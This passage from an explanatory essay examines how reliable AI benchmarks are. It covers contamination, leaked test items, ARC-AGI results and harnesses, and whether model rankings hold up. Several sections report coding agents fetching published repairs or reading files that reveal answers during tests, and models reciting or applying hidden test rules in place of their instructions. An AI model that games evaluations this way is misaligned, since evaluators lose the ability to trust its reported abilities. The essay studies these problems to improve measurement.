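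Many of the faults had also appeared in SWE-bench Verified. Tests required unstated details, and descriptions left out requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* cites a description that asked for one space when the hidden test accepted only two. Other problems had tests that checked too little, so incomplete repairs passed. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%.

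These figures allow a calculation that OpenAI did not publish. A score of 80.3% means the model solved about 587 of the 731 problems. If the engineers were right that 249 were broken, only 482 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Tests that checked too little could account for about 69 of these. That leaves at least 36 passes on problems where the test or description was wrong in some other way. With the agents' lower count, the same calculation gives at least 26. The model may have guessed what the tests required, remembered it or found it somewhere, and it is impossible to tell which from its score.

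In mid-June the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index, because at least some models were copying the correct repair from the project's stored history. The leak happened during the test, not in training.

The same thing has happened in tests of security repairs. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes a Northwestern University test of coding agents on 112 real security bugs. One agent with web access fetched the published repair within its first four actions. Another searched the project's history, found an earlier related repair and copied it almost line for line, as a human programmer might reasonably do. A third read a settings file that pointed to the answer, and its changes matched the official repair exactly.

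The Northwestern researchers also found that benchmarks can accept faulty repairs and reject correct ones. Many security benchmarks check only that the program no longer crashes. The newest of three generations of Claude models met that standard for about 90% of the bugs, but passed the tests written by the projects' own maintainers for only about 61%. In another case, the benchmark failed an agent's correct repair because a test the agent had written clashed with the maintainers' file. Telling the agents how to build and test the code raised their success on C and C++ bugs by 20 points.

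### Familiar tasks with changed rules

Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE, a set of 113 tasks from 91 projects. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, DeepSWE's makers wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects. A model therefore can't have read the answers in a project's history. But once a benchmark is public, developers can train models on its tasks or similar ones.

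Gavin Lo and Justin Lo tested for memorisation with MaxxBench, published in October 2026. They took 89 DeepSWE tasks, made small changes to the requirements or the starting code, such as insisting on lowercase filenames, and updated the tests to match. A model that reads the instructions carefully should cope with these changes, but one that has learned the familiar version may solve that instead.

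*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison with two models on the same software. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed 75.8% of attempts at the original tasks and 62.5% at the changed ones, a drop of 13.3 percentage points. Kimi-K3.1-Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, a drop of 15.8 percentage points. The paper suggests that the models may be overfitted to the original tasks.

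The drops could also mean that the changed tasks are harder. Zhang and colleagues had people and older models try both versions of their test, but the replication has no such baseline. A programmer who had never seen the original might sometimes miss an unusual requirement too. The result is good evidence that the original scores do not carry over to slightly different work, but weaker evidence about why.

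Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker found more direct evidence in a second study, which examined Kimi K3.1 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark that scores agents on practical computer tasks using hidden tests. In 23.3% of attempts, the model's output included rules that existed only in the hidden tests, as if they were in its instructions. This never happened with its predecessor, Kimi K3.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated this study too, on Terminal-Bench 4.0. In one task, the model has to harmonise a melody in the style of a Bach chorale. The task does not specify how high or low each voice may go, but when the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four vocal ranges in the hidden test. The researchers looked for similar cases while the model was solving tasks normally, and then after prompting it to list its instructions. An AI judge decided whether the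 model had stated a hidden rule that it could not have read in the task.

| Setting | Kimi-K3.1-Pro | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the task normally | 9 of 63 tasks | 1 of 63 tasks |
| Listing its instructions | 34 of 66 tasks | 6 of 66 tasks |

Some of these rules might be guesses. Vocal ranges are textbook knowledge, and a musician might well write down similar ones. Asking a model for a list of instructions can also lead it to make some up. The older model is a rough check on this, because it had the same tasks and could have made the same guesses, yet it stated hidden rules far less often. But the newer model may simply be better at guessing what a test will require.

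Schaeffer and Räuker ruled out guessing more convincingly by editing a task so that it contradicted the hidden rule. Kimi K3.1 went on applying the old rule, whereas a model that had only guessed it would have dropped it on reading the opposite in the instructions. Memory can therefore override instructions as well as fill gaps in them, as it did in the `edit_only` case. By Sternberg's or Wang's standard, the model failed to adapt, yet the same behaviour would have scored as a success on the original task.

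### Base models that write out the test

The rest of *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) concerns base models, which have had no post-training. Many researchers build on public base models. The paper examined four of them on 20 benchmarks in subjects including general knowledge, mathematics, science and programming.

Testers often give a base model several solved examples before a new question so that it can pick up the format. They normally stop the model once it has answered, but the researchers let it continue, and a base model then usually writes more questions in the same style. They compared everything it wrote with the benchmark's other items, excluding the solved examples. An item counted as leaked only if the model had reproduced the whole question, any options and the reference answer. They ignored differences in capital letters and spacing but did not count paraphrases.

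On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered one problem and then wrote out the next four in order, each with its official solution. It reproduced the misspelling "examble" in one of them. In a run on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, 14 of the next 15 questions it wrote matched the originals completely. A model can't work out a test's order or its typos from general knowledge.

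The researchers then recalculated each model's score, giving zero for every leaked item but still dividing by the full number of items, and called the result the Anti-Hack score. This table shows the share of items leaked from three of the benchmarks and the average score over all twenty.

| Base model | HumanEval leaked | OpenBookQA leaked | GSM8K leaked | Average score | Average with zero credit |
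|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0.0% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE fell from first to last. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *百度文心开源发布 ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base 高效基座模型，总参数 280B* that Baidu had released the model on 5 November with its own comparison against the same three rivals. Baidu may have included the tests in its training data by accident, since failing to filter out web copies would have the same result. But the other three developers also train on web text, and their models showed little or no leakage, at least on OpenBookQA and GSM8K.

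The paper acknowledges a flaw in the matching rule. WinoGrande, a language test, consists of paired sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model that sees one sentence can produce the other without having seen it before. Each of the four models produced between 12.6% and 14.4% of its items, and the paper does not treat this as evidence of leakage. The zero-credit average still includes WinoGrande, which accounts for over a third of the small losses of DeepSeek and Hy3.

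### What a leaked item should be worth

Giving no credit for leaked items lowers ERNIE's score on GSM8K from 91.21% to 17.21%, a drop of 74 points. This method assumes that the model would have got every leaked item wrong without the leak. The remaining 17.21 points come from the 19.9% of items that did not leak, so the model got about 86% of those right, compared with about 92% of the leaked items. If it would have done as well on the leaked items without the leak as it did on the others, the leak added about five points to its score.

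The paper does not include this calculation, but its figures can be used to repeat it for other benchmarks. The last column gives the range of the other three models' ordinary scores.

| Benchmark | ERNIE's score | With zero credit | Accuracy on leaked items | Accuracy on other items | Other three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 17.2% | 92% | 86% | 72–85% |
| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | 14.2% | 99% | 97% | 88–96% |
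| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 59.2% | 32.8% | 76% | 50% | 48–51% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 92.6% | 83.6% | 98% | 92% | 72–77% |

The leak seems to have mattered most on GPQA, where the questions are hardest. ERNIE got 76% of the leaked items right. On the others it got 50%, about the same as its rivals, so its reported lead of eight points or more looks like it came from memorisation. On OpenBookQA almost every item leaked, but the questions are so easy that the leak could hardly have raised the score.

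ERNIE ranks last of the four models when leaked items count as wrong, but first when they are left out of all twenty benchmarks. Its average is then about 84, while the other three stay between about 78 and 80. Wei and colleagues found that leaving items out is fair only if the leaked items are about as hard as the rest. This method is useless on HumanEval, where only six of the 164 problems remain for ERNIE.

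The probe may also have missed some leaks. ERNIE scored 92% on the supposedly clean MBPP items, 15 to 20 points above its rivals. It could be a much better programmer, but it had almost certainly seen some of those items. Only 9.2% of MBPP counted as leaked under the strict rule, which required ERNIE to write out the official solution as well as the question, but it wrote out the full question for 25.4% of the items. The 86% on GSM8K may be too high for the same reason.

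Giving leaked items zero credit also doesn't produce a safe minimum score if some leaks go undetected. HumanEval+ reuses HumanEval's questions with more thorough tests, and its official solutions may differ from HumanEval's. ERNIE reproduced the questions for 98.8% of HumanEval+ items but the matching official solutions for only 6.1%, so zero credit lowered its score only from 84.76% to 78.66%. If reciting the question is enough to count an item as leaked, the score falls to 1.22%, and ERNIE's average over all twenty benchmarks falls from 68.55 to 60.93.

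Giving a model zero credit for leaked questions sets a lower bound on what it could score unaided if the probe has found every leak, but even then the result is not an estimate of ability. ERNIE's 17.21% on GSM8K could come from a model that can solve most grade-school problems, or from one that can solve few but has memorised more answers than the probe revealed. New problems like those Zhang and colleagues wrote would help distinguish the two, provided that Baidu had not also trained the model on close imitations.

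## Tests designed to require adaptation: the ARC-AGI series

New problems can show whether a model relies on stored answers, but they stay new only until someone publishes them or a developer trains on close imitations. Testers who want to measure adaptation year after year therefore need to keep their problems secret, replace them regularly, or generate new ones with a program.

### Secret, renewed and generated items

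The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't check the items. Engineers found the broken problems in SWE-bench Verified because they could read them, and a secret test with the same faults could mislead people for years. It is also hard to keep a test secret. A commercial model runs on its developer's computers, so the tester has to send it the questions. Running the model on the tester's own machines would avoid this, but the developers of the strongest models don't release their weights.

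School exams use a new paper every year. Someone has to write and test the new questions, and scores from different years are hard to compare because a fall from 70% to 60% may only mean that the new paper was harder. Old papers also become practice material. AIME has new problems every year, but they resemble the old ones closely enough for developers to train models on the style.

Once someone has written a generator, producing more test items takes almost no effort, and the C-Test's sequences even come with a calculated difficulty. But every item follows rules that the generator's author thought of. A program that generates three-digit additions tests adding fairly, but it never gives a new kind of problem to a child who has learned to carry. Anyone who builds a similar generator can also produce unlimited practice material.

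The ARC-AGI benchmarks rely mainly on secret items. In 2026 their makers also replaced the format, partly because they believed developers had trained their models too heavily on the old one.

### A puzzle in coloured grids

Chollet released the first version, then called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in 2019 with the paper that set out his formula. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, an input and an output, and the taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. A very small puzzle of this kind might look like this, with 0 for an empty cell and 3 and 6 for two colours:

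```
          Example 1    Example 2    Test
Input     3 0 0        0 3 0        6 0 0
          0 0 6        0 0 0        0 0 3
          0 0 0        0 6 0        3 0 0

Output    0 0 0        0 0 0        ?
          0 0 0        0 3 0
          3 0 6        0 6 0
```

In Example 1, the coloured cells seem to move to the bottom row. In Example 2, the 3 stops just above the 6 instead of sharing its cell, so the cells seem to fall and stack like bricks. In the test, the 6 should land on the 3 in the first column, and the other 3 should drop to the bottom of the third. The rows of the answer, from top to bottom, are 0 0 0, 6 0 0 and 3 0 3.

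*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) describes a puzzle in which red line segments act as mirrors. After seeing two examples, the test-taker must draw cyan diamonds symmetrically around the segments, with two attempts to get every cell right. Random guessing is almost certain to fail, since even a grid of nine cells can be filled with ten colours in a billion ways, and real grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns.

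Chollet's formula divides by prior knowledge and experience, so the puzzles require little of either. A typical puzzle has three examples and assumes only the knowledge psychologists believe infants are born with. People wrote all 1,000 puzzles by hand and gave each its own rule, so that learning one should help little with the next. Chollet published 800 and kept 200 secret.

According to Vahdati and colleagues, the average tester solved 60% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI's harder second version, though at least two testers solved each one. ARC-AGI's makers often say that humans solve 100% of the tasks, but this does not describe a typical person.

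### Results on the first two versions

The first version went unsolved for about five years. In 2020 the winner of a public competition solved about 20% of the secret puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best competition entry reached 53.5% using test-time training, in which a system adjusts its weights using each new puzzle's examples before answering.

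ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize is the foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the benchmarks and competitions. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public puzzles, which Chollet had published for that purpose, but ARC Prize still called the result a surprising advance in adapting to novel tasks.

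The second version, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its puzzles need more steps. People took about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds for one from the second. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24%. By early 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6%, and in November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Astra and several of its rivals scored 98.5% on the first version.

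Competition entries, which run offline with limited computing, also improved. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that in December 2026 four teams passed 85% on the second version's secret puzzles, and Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. Because the entries ran offline, their makers could not see the questions.

A model can score high on ARC-AGI without having any other ability. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million weights that researchers trained from scratch only on ARC data. It solved about 76% of the first version's public evaluation puzzles after roughly four hours on one chip, but it can't write a sentence or add up a bill. It scored about 17% on the second version. Much of what it had learned therefore did not carry over even to harder puzzles in the same format.

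### The colour code

A person sees an ARC puzzle as coloured squares, but a language model receives it as rows of numbers. ARC assigns each number a fixed colour, such as green for 3 and magenta for 6. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but the model's reasoning still included "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)".

The model is unlikely to have guessed the colours for 3 and 6, since picking two different colours at random from ARC's ten would have given it a 1 in 90 chance of getting both right. It also didn't use the standard numbering of terminal colours, in which 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) conclude in *ARC Prize 2025* that ARC material was well represented in the model's training data.

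The evidence shows that the model knew the format, but not that it had seen any secret puzzle. Hundreds of ARC puzzles and a lot of writing about them are public, so a model trained on the web would probably pick up the code by accident. Chollet and colleagues say they can't tell whether the exposure was deliberate or how much it raised scores.

### Practice on generated puzzles

Familiarity with a test's format can help a model interpret the numbers in a puzzle. A developer could also use the format to prepare a model for secret puzzles without seeing them, as the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an April paper on the third version, explains. The developer asks a model to invent and solve puzzles in the ARC style, and a program checks the solutions. The developer then trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers and repeats the process, which can produce millions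 of puzzles.

If puzzle writers draw on 200 basic rules, such as "cells fall" or "copy the largest shape", and each puzzle combines two, there are 19,900 possible pairs. A million generated puzzles would cover each pair about fifty times, so the model would already have practised the combination used in any secret puzzle and would only have to recognise it.

If each puzzle combined three rules, there would be about 1.3 million combinations, and a million random puzzles would cover about half of them. With four rules, they would cover about 1.5%. Puzzles that combine more rules are therefore harder to prepare for, although a developer can also generate more puzzles.

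This is benchmark-targeted training, like practising on new MuSR stories, so keeping the test items secret does not prevent it. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, such practice can considerably reduce or even remove the need to adapt during the test. The benchmark's makers believe this happened with the first two versions, whether or not developers intended it.

The scores are still informative. Ordinary language models improved enormously between 2019 and 2024 without doing well on ARC, and scores jumped only when developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. Models of this kind were soon much better at mathematics and programming, so the jump reflected a real change. Later scores are harder to interpret because developers had more time to prepare for the benchmark.

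### Games without instructions

ARC Prize launched the third version, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It consists of 135 small games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to find out by trying things and watching what changes.

Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones require the player to combine what they have learned. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, such as a key that opens a door. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

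To check that the games differed from one another, the makers asked whether a single program could solve two of them in at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. If two solutions take 400 lines each, and one program of 400 lines or fewer solves both games, the games probably share too much. This test applies the idea behind Chollet's generalisation difficulty to pairs of games, but it compares them only with each other and can't show whether a game resembles something a developer has generated privately. The makers also tried to avoid existing video games.

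Only 25 of the games are public, whereas the second version had about ten public puzzles for every private one, which gave developers far more to practise on. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 hidden games and uses another 55, which it guards more closely, for its competition. It designed the hidden games to be harder than the public ones, with mostly different rules.

ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying moves recorded from human players. This works because the games have no randomness, just as it did for the Brute on Atari. ARC Prize therefore keeps public-game scores off its official leaderboard.

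### How the scoring works

A player's score on each level depends on how many actions it takes compared with people:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If people need 10 actions to finish a level and the system needs 20, the system scores (10/20)² = 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. Squaring the ratio penalises trial and error heavily. Only moves in the game count, so a system can think between them for any length of time without losing marks. ARC Prize stops a system after five times as many actions as people need, which has little effect on its score because a level finished that slowly would earn at most 4%.

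Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the game's score and the last 5/15. A system that finishes only the first three can score at most 6/15, or 40%, however quickly it plays. The overall score is the average across games.

Accounts of the human baseline differ. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, published at the launch, defines it as the second-best of ten first-time players and says that a level's score can't exceed 100%. The April paper defines it as the upper median, by number of actions, of everyone who completed the level, which is the third-best out of four or five. It also allows a level's score to reach 115%, so a quick level can make up for a slow one, but limits the score for a whole game to 100%. ARC Prize's September post on GPT-6 Astra describes the baseline only as the median and does not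 mention a cap.

The April rules are the ones to use for the autumn results because they state the method most fully, agree with the September post, and are still used in a paper published in November. The choice of rules can make a large difference to a score. If five people finish a level in 10, 12, 14, 16 and 20 actions and an AI system takes 14, the system scores 73% against the second-best player but 100% against the median.

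Even so, 100% is more than most people would get. Only players who finished a level count towards its baseline, and a game needed only two of the ten people who tried it to finish. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The squared ratio is part of the reason. Someone who needs twice the baseline on one level and half of it on the next gets 25% and 115%, an average of 70%.

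### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, every leading model scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* looks at how two slightly later models failed. The models often noticed what a key did without working out how to use it to win. They also mistook new games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted moves testing rules that did not apply.

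In one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that clicking teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept the same assumption and never recovered. The first level was easy enough to win for the wrong reason, and that early success made the model less likely to adapt.

Scores then rose quickly. This table shows results on the hidden games with ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every model, and with a harness that uses features built by the model's developer.

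| Model | Released in 2026 | Standard harness | Developer's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

In November, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported 79% for Fable 5.2 on the standard harness. The 81.2% comes from Faisal's account of ARC Prize's December results. ARC Prize doesn't name the harness for the model's 97.7%, but it is presumably the one with the developer's features, as for the other models.

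Scores in the offline competition also rose. The winner of its first milestone prize scored 1.21%, and the final winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% on the most closely guarded games.

A test is saturated when the top systems score so high that it no longer separates them. AI systems took about five years to reach 87.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI, less than a year to reach 84.6% on the second, and under six months to reach 99.9% on the third.

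### What the harness changes

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained GPT-5.6 Sol's low score by pointing out that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

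OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and summarised older material instead of deleting it, a method called compaction. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. The Decoder reported that this beat Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two scores can't be compared because Opus 5's came from the hidden games, which are harder.

Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's complaint. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He allowed general settings that any customer can use, provided that testers report them and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

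The effect on GPT-6 Astra was even larger. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores at six levels of reasoning effort, from none to the maximum. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features, so the model did better with those features and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. The 99.9% run cost about $18,800, compared with $26,100 for the 62.7% run.

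TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises reports that compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol used the standard harness. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%.

A harness can also contain solutions that people have worked out. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built a harness that let a model run code to search its record of the game. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game with the harness and 0% without it. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The Decoder described the first game as known and the second as unfamiliar. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that gains on games the builders have seen don't carry over to new ones.

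The example doesn't quite fit that conclusion. According to the paper, the builders worked on three games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and neither game in the example is among them. The result does show that a harness can solve one game completely and be useless on another, but it is weaker evidence that the difference came from having seen the first game.

A model's performance may also depend on the form in which it sees the screen. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of one game in several forms. When the model saw the level as rows of numbers, it failed after 200 to 300 actions. When it saw a picture, it finished in 12 to 24. When it also had a description of the layout and could write code, it needed 6, while people needed about 10. Banwait ran each version once, on one level, so the exact figures mean little. But people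 always see a picture, so some of the early gap between people and models may have come from differences in how they saw the games.

### Adaptation, software or practice

Astra's action counts are the best evidence that it adapts. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public for comparison. With OpenAI's features and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even when they won.

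Astra's notes support the same conclusion. It invented a compact shorthand to record where things were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In a separate test where it could write code, it played a maze game with guards and moving patrols. It first wrote a pathfinding program, then added rules for combat, then a model of the patrols. It used another program to check its predictions against what happened, whereas Opus 4.7 did not test its teleporting theory.

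The same model scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness, which could be a reason to credit the software. But OpenAI's features let the model keep its own earlier thoughts and contain no information about the games. A person who forgot every plan after each move and had only a notepad would play badly too, and we would not call restoring their memory outside help. If the system being tested includes the model's notes and conversation, the higher score is a better measure of how well that system adapts. The standard harness is still better for comparing models from different developers.

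The harness can't explain the whole improvement either, because scores also rose when the harness stayed similar and the model changed. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between two OpenAI models. With harnesses that kept the models' reasoning and summarised older material, the earlier model scored 38.3% on the easier public games and the later one scored 99.9% on the harder hidden games.

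Practice on similar games is harder to rule out. Developers could generate games in the ARC-AGI-3 style and train models on them, as the benchmark's makers suspect they did with grid puzzles. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls this domain-specific overfitting. ARC Prize says its official leaderboard tries to discount scores gained this way, but it can't see what a commercial model was trained on. Its post on Astra does not discuss the question.

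Keeping the games secret is only a partial safeguard. The teams in the offline competition built their systems specifically for ARC-AGI-3, and the best of them solved most of the closely guarded games. Preparing for this type of game can therefore help with games that nobody on the team has seen, but only to a degree. One entrant found that results on the public games predicted leaderboard scores poorly, and Banwait's system averaged about 59% on the public games in one run but scored 16.53% on the hidden ones. The two scores were calculated differently and the hidden games are harder, so the gap does not show how much of the public score came from familiarity.

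Practice on similar games would also lower Astra's action counts, so the low counts don't show how much it adapted. A player who has met hundreds of similar games tries the most likely rules first and explores less. People also bring years of experience with games, but no one can say how Astra's experience compares. A system with the same score and less practice would have adapted more, and by Chollet's definition it would be more intelligent.

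The makers' measurements could help show whether a system is learning a game or recognising it. For each game, they estimate the fewest actions that someone who already knew the rules would need, and they also give the best result by a first-time player. The difference is the number of extra actions needed to find out how the game works. A system that regularly finished with almost no exploratory moves would probably have recognised the game, whereas one that explored, made mistakes and corrected them would be learning it. The published average does not distinguish between these cases.

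Astra most likely adapts during a game, and its memory and broad training probably make this easier. Its notes and programs would be hard to explain as recall, because they contain details of particular games and grow as the model learns more. It is unknown how well Astra would have scored without similar practice.

ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency in actions, so its scores also leave out the cost of thinking. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 for each of the 55 hidden games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. That difference matters under Wang's definition, which requires a system to work with limited resources.

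### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". ARC Prize agreed that the result was a major milestone and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but did not call it AGI, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The ARC-AGI-3 games cover a narrow range of skills in a fixed format. Each game has a definite goal and rules that never change during play, whereas a person starting a business has to decide what to aim for while customers and competitors keep changing their behaviour.

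ARC Prize had said at the launch that a top score would not prove AGI, but Chollet argued then that a true AGI would eventually solve the games, since ordinary people can. That makes solving them necessary for AGI but not sufficient.

The risk in this position is that no score could ever count as success, because the makers can always write another test. In December 2024 Chollet answered that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This could in principle happen, and how quickly AI beat the third version suggests that such tasks are getting harder to find. But people might fail to find any partly because they hadn't looked hard or imaginatively enough.

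The ARC Prize Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, not just the use of known ones. These tasks will be harder to score than a game. In a game, the test's makers can count the moves taken to reach a goal they chose, but they can't list in advance every new idea that would deserve credit.

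## What benchmark scores still predict

Benchmark scores could still rank models correctly, even though leaked answers and years of practice may have inflated them, just as a bathroom scale that reads three kilograms too high still shows which member of a family is heaviest. Someone choosing a model mostly needs to know the order. The ranking is reliable only if the error is about the same for every model.

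### Rankings that survived a new test

Throughout the 2010s, researchers compared object-recognition programs on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network easily beat the other programs, which Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) credits with starting the deep learning revolution. Researchers then tuned their programs against the same test for years. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by repeating the original procedure. The programs were less accurate on the new images, but their ranking largely held.

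The computer scientist Moritz Hardt describes similar results in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay on the website of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of ten kinds of thing, such as frogs and trucks, ranks programs in much the same order as ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot from noisy web data. They matched ImageNet's size but made the dataset as different as they could in other ways. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy figures do not carry over, even between similar datasets, so Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

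Statisticians advise restricting access to test sets, but machine learning researchers publish theirs online. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and thinks researchers avoided the consequences mostly by luck.

A rough calculation shows why the damage was limited. More than 15,000 papers have reported results on CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test images. If 15,000 programs each had a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error of each score would be 0.3 percentage points. The luckiest program would score about 91.2%, which is four standard errors, or 1.2 points, too high. Adjusting a program after each result can inflate scores more, but a large test stays useful for a long time if nobody trains on its answers.

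The competitors also trained on the same images, so their scores differed mainly because of how their programs were designed. In *Benchmarking Culture*, a post on his blog, argmin, Recht argues that machine learning relies heavily on such comparisons. No formal proof can guarantee that a program will work on new examples, he argues, so the field "has no foundation beyond evaluation".

### What changed with language models

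Language models train on different collections of text, and outsiders seldom know what they contain. Hardt compares the result to an exam in which a weaker student beats a better one by cramming. For example, Baidu's base model ranked first or last depending on how auditors treated its leaked test items.

Hardt's remedy is to train every model on the same practice material for a task before testing it, so that all are equally prepared. In the experiment that planted copies of the MATH test in training data, practice problems raised the scores of the cleaner models and lowered those of the heavily contaminated ones, which gives the remedy some support. But outsiders can apply it only to models whose weights they can adjust.

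Combining many tasks into one ranking causes another problem. Hardt compares it to an election, since every method of combining preferences has some drawback, and says that adding weak models to a popular leaderboard can change the order at the top. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by their average position on three tests:

| Test | Order with two models | Order with four models |
|---|---|---|
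| 1 | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | B, A | B, C, D, A |

With only models A and B, A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67, so A leads. Adding models C and D worsens A's average to 2 and leaves B's at 1.67, so B leads, although neither A nor B has changed. Averaging scores instead of ranks would avoid this, but tests with widely spread scores would then count for more.

Even so, language models rank in much the same order across tests of ability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* found agreement between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, both among models released before October 2024 and among those released after. Someone looking for the most capable model overall can therefore learn a good deal from any sound benchmark.

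The same study found much weaker agreement among safety benchmarks. One of them, BBQ, tests for social bias. A typical item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may choose John, but so may a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to rankings on other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ is often the only bias test that developers report when they release a commercial model.

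### Benchmarks that no longer separate the leaders

A ranking also stops being useful when the best models are too close to tell apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference, measured this on 60 text benchmarks. Their index is

index = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. The index is 1 if the top five models are tied and approaches 0 as the gap grows. It was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and Akhtar and colleagues classed those 29 as highly saturated.

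The figure of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. To stop a few very large tests from dominating, they treated a benchmark with n items as if it had only √n. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88% on a test of 10,000 items. The index is about 0.8, which is highly saturated, if the test is counted as 100 items, but practically zero if all 10,000 are counted. When they repeated the analysis with the full number of items, the order of the benchmarks from least to most saturated hardly changed, but only 18% stayed in the same category. They also found that larger tests were less saturated, which the formula makes likely because more items mean a smaller standard error.

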